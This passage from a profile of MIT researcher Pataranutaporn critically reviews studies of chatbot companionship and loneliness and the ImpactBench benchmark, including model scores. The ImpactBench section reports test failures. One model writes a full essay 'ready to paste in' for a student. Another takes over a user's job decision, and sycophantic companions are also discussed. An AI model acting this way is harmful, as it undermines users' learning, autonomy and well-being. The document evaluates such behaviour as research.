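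For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation. One group received personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Another received impersonal ones, such as whether remote work makes people more productive, and the third talked about whatever they liked. Participants reported how lonely they were, how much they socialized with real people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether their use of it had become a problem.

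None of these assignments made a significant difference to the outcomes, according to Fang and colleagues' October 2025 revision of the paper. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, but participants had chosen for themselves how much to use the chatbot.

The first announcement, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reported findings that sounded more striking. It linked voice modes to better well-being in brief use and worse well-being in prolonged daily use, and linked impersonal conversations to more dependence among heavy users. These findings compare people by how long they used ChatGPT, which participants chose during the experiment. Random assignment does not guarantee that such groups are alike, so the findings are weaker evidence than the word "randomized" suggests.

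The link between heavy use and loneliness has several possible explanations. ChatGPT may take up time that people would have spent with friends, lonely people may turn to it more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. The press often overlooked this uncertainty. Tech.co, for example, ran the headline *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*, although the article itself calls the result a correlation. Bloomberg was more careful and reported Fang's warning against drawing such conclusions from the findings, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

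The experiment also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it could compare an engaging voice with plain text but could not show whether four weeks of chatting left people lonelier than four weeks without a chatbot.

Three OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the study had critics inside the company, who considered it too small and its design insufficiently rigorous. A small study can miss a modest effect, so the size could help explain the null results, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a correlation that the team did find. In their joint statement, the partners had already acknowledged that the studies relied on self-reports, covered only English conversations with participants in the United States, and may have been too short to detect meaningful changes. They also advised readers not to generalize the results.

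OpenAI was studying its own product, and its employees helped write the paper. The researchers preregistered the experiment and obtained approval from an ethics board, and MIT ran it. Preregistration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, and the finding about heavy users did not flatter OpenAI. The company was presumably glad, though, to learn that its engaging voice did no measurable harm. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

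No exact replication has settled the question of cause, but two studies from 2026 address what the experiment left out. The first compared a chatbot with alternatives by having 296 first-semester university students either text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). This is evidence against using chatbots to relieve loneliness, but it does not show that they cause it.

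The second, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may make them lonelier over time. If so, the competing explanations for the OpenAI result could both be right. Following people over time helps establish which change came first, but without random assignment it cannot rule out other causes.

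### "My Boyfriend is AI"

Pataranutaporn turned to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, to study people who consider themselves in love with a chatbot. Little can be learned about them from averages over a thousand ordinary users. One member had announced an engagement to a chatbot called Kasper after five months of "dating". Kasper described a ring, and the user found some rings online and sent it photos to choose from.

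*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Software grouped posts with similar meanings, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) described each group, and the researchers checked the descriptions. The six resulting themes were dating and romance, support among members, introductions of AI partners, grief over model updates, relationships with ChatGPT in particular, and pictures of the couples. The same model then answered 19 questions about each post, such as what need the relationship met and what harm the user reported.

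Many relationships had started by accident, while the person was using a chatbot for something else. Members reported less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health, and some bought wedding rings. Far fewer reported harm, but some acknowledged emotional dependence or felt detached from reality. Others grieved when a company updated its model and their partner's personality changed. This last harm is specific to AI companions, because a company can alter thousands of relationships at once for reasons unrelated to any of them.

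The paper usefully describes what people on the forum talk about, but it cannot establish how AI companionship affects people in general. Its posters chose to join a supportive community and write about their relationships. People who gave up on their AI partner, or felt ashamed of it, are less likely to appear. The study also used only top-ranked posts, and the members who determine the rankings may prefer happy ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit limited them to these posts and that they had no demographic data. They argue that anonymity makes people more candid than they would be in a survey. That may be true of those who post, but the study still lacks accounts from people who don't.

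The labels are also imprecise. When the team had a second language model repeat the task, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's, with a correlation of about 0.52 on questions that had a single answer. Two models can also make the same mistakes, so comparing a sample of labels with human judgments would have been a better check.

Later studies widened the sample. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used several language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight companion communities, selected with search terms that favored talk of relationships. Even so, only 45 percent of the posts were about the user's own relationship with a bot. Among the 970 that focused on relationships, companionship and romance each made up about 46 percent and sexual content 8 percent. *Technically Love* (2026) traces how accounts of AI romance changed over time across a broader set of communities.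 Neither study is a replication, and both still rely on people who choose to post.

### Addictive intelligence

Pataranutaporn and Mahari had raised these worries in 2024, using the term "addictive intelligence" for harmful patterns of AI use. According to the MIT Media Lab, they argued that AI companions are hard to resist and that new forms of regulation could protect people. Their concerns included people relying too much on AI, putting off professional help, and withdrawing from others. Sycophancy makes the argument plausible, because a companion that always agrees and never needs anything is easier company than a friend. Someone who gets used to it may find friends more tiring.

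One piece of evidence for the appeal of such companions is an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations, in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. OpenAI's much larger analysis found that emotional engagement was rare. Both results can be correct, because the second most common use may still be a small share of the total, and the samples may have differed. But OpenAI's result suggests that dependence is a problem for a minority. Emotionally expressive conversations were concentrated in a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. As the partners noted, a serious effect on such a small group could easily be missed in an average over all users.

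"Addictive" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. Addiction implies that people lose control over their use and continue despite harm, and a correlation between heavy use and loneliness shows neither. Some people do describe their own use as an addiction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the MIT lab later tested a newer OpenAI model in simulated mental health crises, the model had improved significantly but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

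The Reddit analysis also complicates the case for regulation. Much of the forum's discussion is about ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and many members found a companion without looking for one. Rules that cover only products sold as companions would leave these members out.

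## Professorship, research group and the Advancing Humans with AI program

Pataranutaporn finished his doctorate in September 2024 and became a professor a year later. He probably held a postdoctoral position in between. A news story about Future You that the MIT Media Lab lists among its press coverage calls him a "postdoctorate", but the lab's announcement of his professorship mentions no such position and describes him as a recent graduate.

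In spring 2025, he and Maes launched Advancing Humans with AI (AHA), a Media Lab research program on how AI can help people flourish. His assistant professorship in media arts and sciences began on September 1, 2025. He also founded the Cyborg Psychology research group, named after the approach in his dissertation. He still held all three positions in late 2026. His MIT Media Lab profile also lists him as an advisor to the Psychology of Technology Institute and to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

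His own research group runs experiments on how AI affects learning, decisions and attachment. AHA, which he leads with Maes, is broader, and much of its work is bringing in outsiders through symposia, workshops and joint projects. Its known funders include the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization that supported a workshop in 2025, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, which supported the benchmark that came out of that workshop.

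His dissertation won a 2026 Psychology of Technology Dissertation Award. From its name, the award appears to come from the institute he advises, though he may have taken on that role after winning. His profile also lists a place among TIME's best inventions of 2023, apparently for the work on recycling plastic in space.

### ImpactBench

ImpactBench, the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans, is a standard set of tests for comparing how AI models behave toward their users. Most benchmarks measure how well models solve problems. ImpactBench began at AHA's workshop in October 2025, where 80 experts from more than 40 institutions drew up 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, according to the MIT Media Lab. It came out a year later, led by the Media Lab with the Psychology of Technology Institute, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, and the business school of the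 University of California, Berkeley. Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, who had worked on the follow-up studies of false memories, is the paper's first author, and Pataranutaporn is the last.

His profile calls ImpactBench the first open benchmark for the human impact of AI. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, because it draws on 26 benchmarks, some of which, such as HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, had already scored models on how they treat people's well-being. Its newer feature is testing all of these criteria in the same kind of extended conversation.

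*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a learner who cannot decide between a design and a programming course and asks the AI to choose.

The first step is to write a metric, which describes one behavior that someone could spot in a transcript. The idea comes from an existing benchmark or from an expert. The expert doesn't need to know how to program, but has to define the behavior, cite evidence that it matters for well-being, and give examples of answers that do and do not show it. A language model, Claude Opus 5, drafts the metric, and researchers revise it. A metric is positive if the behavior is desirable and negative if it is undesirable. This example uses a positive metric, which is that the AI should invite the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests and priorities.

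Next, GPT-5.6 Sol writes three situations in which the behavior could occur. Each has a teenage version and an adult version, so the learner might be in secondary school in one and in adult education in the other. The scenario includes a hidden goal, to make the AI fail, and planned moves called anchors. For instance, the learner might stress in the third turn that the enrollment deadline is close.

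Claude Sonnet 5 then plays the learner for up to six turns. It follows the plan but writes its own messages in response to the tested model, and the software adds a few typing errors to them. In this case, it keeps pressing for a direct recommendation.

A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the finished conversation and decides whether the AI invited the learner to analyze the options. If the AI compared the courses itself instead, the answer is no. The judge is not told whether the metric is positive or negative, and the software later converts the judge's answer into a pass or fail.

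Finally, the software combines the results from each model's six conversations per metric, so a model that made the invitation in four of them would score 67 percent. It then pools the conversations by subarea, such as learning or privacy, and by three broad areas: psychological, physical and social. Testing ten models on 809 metrics took 48,540 conversations.

The metric in this example rewards much the same behavior that the questioning AI showed in the 2023 experiment. But choosing a course differs from a logic exercise, and a user who repeatedly asks for a recommendation may really want one. In one test conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a simulated user a framework for thinking about a job offer. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a harm because the model took over the user's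 decision. But the user had asked for a definite answer, so how bad the reply is depends on how much one values a person's independence over their stated wishes.

### Results by model

These are the percentages of conversations in which each model passed:

| Model | Showed desirable behavior | Avoided undesirable behavior | Avoided undesirable behavior (psychological only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
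| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 66.3 | 55.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8 | 50.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 38.7 | 31.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

The models differed by about 16 points on desirable behavior and by almost 39 on undesirable behavior, so someone choosing between them would learn more from the scores on undesirable behavior. All ten did better on the metrics for desirable behavior, but the two kinds of metric test different behaviors, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that this result does not show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful.

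Learning was the weakest subarea. Models passed 45.9 percent of the positive tests and only 16.3 percent of the negative ones. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model began by asking for the student's ideas and ended by supplying a complete essay, "ready to paste in." Models also did badly at keeping an emotional distance. They passed the metric about soliciting further conversation in one conversation out of 60.

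Models were slightly better at avoiding harm with simulated teenagers than with adults, by 2.7 points overall, but they did worse with teenagers on a few metrics. For example, they were 26.7 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try on their own. That would be a serious concern if real, but it could be chance, because the difference is about eight conversations out of 30 and the team singled out this metric from hundreds.

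The exact ranking deserves little weight. Terra's lead over Luna on positive metrics is well within the margin of error, and it reverses if either of two large benchmarks is left out. Luna also judged the conversations, and Sonnet 5 simulated the users. An AI judge may prefer answers that resemble its own, so it would be worth checking whether human experts also rank the two OpenAI models first. On one set of negative metrics, about AI that intrudes on people's planning, all ten models failed every conversation. The team wants to audit the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

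MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the AI Nutrition Label* describes the benchmark as independent because the models are evaluated by researchers, as they are, rather than by AI companies. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the benchmark, but Google's two models finished in the middle and near the bottom, so there is no sign that the funding helped them. The results also date quickly. The paper cites documentation for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither is among the ten models.

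### The AI Nutrition Label

MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* summarizes these results for people who don't read benchmarks, such as a parent choosing a homework helper. It gives each model letter grades for how well it avoids each kind of harm and promotes each benefit. The label is unusually open because readers can trace a grade to the metrics behind it and then to the conversations themselves. The lab calls the label a work in progress.

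In a sample comparison in the paper, GPT-5.6 Luna gets an overall B- and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+. Their scores are 0.71 and 0.69, so the letters exaggerate a trivial difference. The category grades are more useful. Luna gets a B+ for avoiding toxicity and Sonnet a C, but Sonnet gets an A for avoiding sexual and intimate behavior and Luna a B. Both get a D- for promoting the user's agency. Sonnet gets a D- for promoting learning and Luna an F.

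The AI label is more like a school report than a nutrition label, because its grade includes a judgment about what is acceptable. A nutrition label lists how much sugar a product contains and leaves the buyer to decide whether that is too much. This difference matters if governments start to rely on the AI label, as some supporters hope. One of them, the investor Vinod Khosla, said that legislators cannot make intelligent choices without such a label.

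### Can simulated users stand in for people?

The simulated users are the most questionable part of the method. No person took part in the 48,540 conversations, so they cannot show whether people become lonelier, learn less or depend more on a chatbot. ImpactBench instead measures behavior that experts expect to affect people. Erika Anderson, who took part in the 2025 workshop, had already noted in her account of it, *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, that benchmarks do not show actual human impact.

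Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Ten experts from the project rated 86 of the conversations and judged 81 percent of the users at least somewhat realistic. They also found that users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 percent of the conversations. That is surely more pressure than most people apply when they ask for help choosing a course.

One small check suggests that this pressure is not the main cause of the failures. When the team removed the instructions telling the simulated user to provoke a failure, the failure rate fell only from 39.8 to 35.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the check covered only 12 metrics and still used simulated users rather than real people.

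Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They describe the scenarios as controlled stress tests and say that the failure rates don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. They argue that simulation makes comparison fair because a simulated learner can mention the same deadline to all ten models. Real conversations show what people actually ask, but they don't put every model in the same situation. The anchors seem to help make the tests consistent. Repeated runs of a scenario differed in which of its objectives they covered 6 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without anchors. The team wants to pair simulation with evidence from real users, and MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission* mentions plans to run the metrics on donated chats and on transcripts from court cases about people who suffered extreme harm.

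This is a reasonable defense of using ImpactBench to compare models, but a weaker defense of the benchmark's name, which implies that it measures impact on humans. Language models may also be poor at representing a person's inner state. A 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), in which Pataranutaporn was involved, found that they were poor at estimating people's well-being. Estimating how someone feels is a different task from playing a user in a chat, but simulating a lonely or distressed user requires some of the same understanding.

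The scoring also has a problem that more realistic users would not solve. A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and the judge agreed with the majority of them in 83 percent of cases. But that figure comes from only the 36 conversations that several experts rated, all from an earlier set of models. The experts agreed least about whether an AI had supported learning step by step, with pairs of them giving the same rating only 44 percent of the time. The models also scored worst on learning, which may partly reflect an unclear standard, although the essay that Sonnet wrote for a student is hard to defend under any standard.

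### Neural transparency

ImpactBench tests models after a company has built them, but many people now make their own chatbots by writing instructions for an existing model. Someone who writes "always be supportive" may get a chatbot that agrees with everything and discover this only after using it for a while. Sheer Karny, who also worked on ImpactBench, and Anthony Baez worked with Pataranutaporn on an interface that warns people beforehand by showing them what happens inside the model, an approach they call neural transparency.

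In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) record a model's internal activity under pairs of instructions that produce opposite behavior, such as one that makes it empathetic and one that makes it cold. They subtract one recording from the other to get a pattern that represents empathy, and do the same for toxicity, sycophancy and other traits. When a user writes new instructions, an interface can show how strongly the model's activity matches each pattern before anyone chats with it.

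In an online experiment, the team compared this interface with one that showed nothing about the model's internals. People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyze. This is a good argument that users need help, since most presumably thought they knew what they were making.

Users' expectations were compared with the model's internal activity, though, rather than with how the chatbot went on to treat people. If a user expected an empathetic chatbot and the interface showed little empathy, the user may have been wrong, or the pattern of activity may have been a poor measure of empathy. The misjudgments also do not show that the interface fixes the problem. That would require evidence that people get better at predicting what their chatbot will do after using the interface. Pataranutaporn was still developing these tools in 2026.

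### California's law on companion chatbots

According to his profile, Pataranutaporn's research shaped child-protection legislation. This appears to be California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025. According to Built In, a technology news site, the state's legislation regulates how companion chatbots handle conversations about sex, suicide and self-harm.

Most of the evidence for his influence comes from his own institution. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that earlier AHA research "was cited as a key inspiration" for the bill, but doesn't say who cited it or which study they meant. *Reading the Label on AI*, a newsletter article about the benchmark (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), makes a more modest claim, crediting the MIT team together with other labs.

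The OpenAI experiment would have been an odd basis for a law about children, since it enrolled only adults. The 2024 argument about "addictive intelligence" is a more likely source. Supporters of the bill quite plausibly used this work to make their case, but "shaped" implies more, that some part of the law exists or reads as it does because of the research. Neither the lab nor the newsletter identifies such a part.

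### Art, teaching and work in Thailand

Outside research, Pataranutaporn co-created and co-wrote *Tomorrow and I*, a science fiction anthology series that Netflix released in 2024. He and the Thai choreographer Pichet Klunchun combined classical Thai dance with virtual avatars in a work that appeared at Taiwan's National Theater and Concert Hall in 2024 and at the Holland Festival in 2025. The Media Lab reports that a project on Thai dance and AI won the AI Creative Future Grand Prix. In 2020, he helped design a course on AI-generated media. The lab calls it MIT's first on the subject, while his profile describes it as one of the first on generative AI. The Thai company KBTG has supported his research with funding and staff, and the Media Lab has since expanded its partnership with the company in Bangkok. Future You is probably his most widely used project, although his current profile gives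 its reach as more than 100 countries rather than more than 190.
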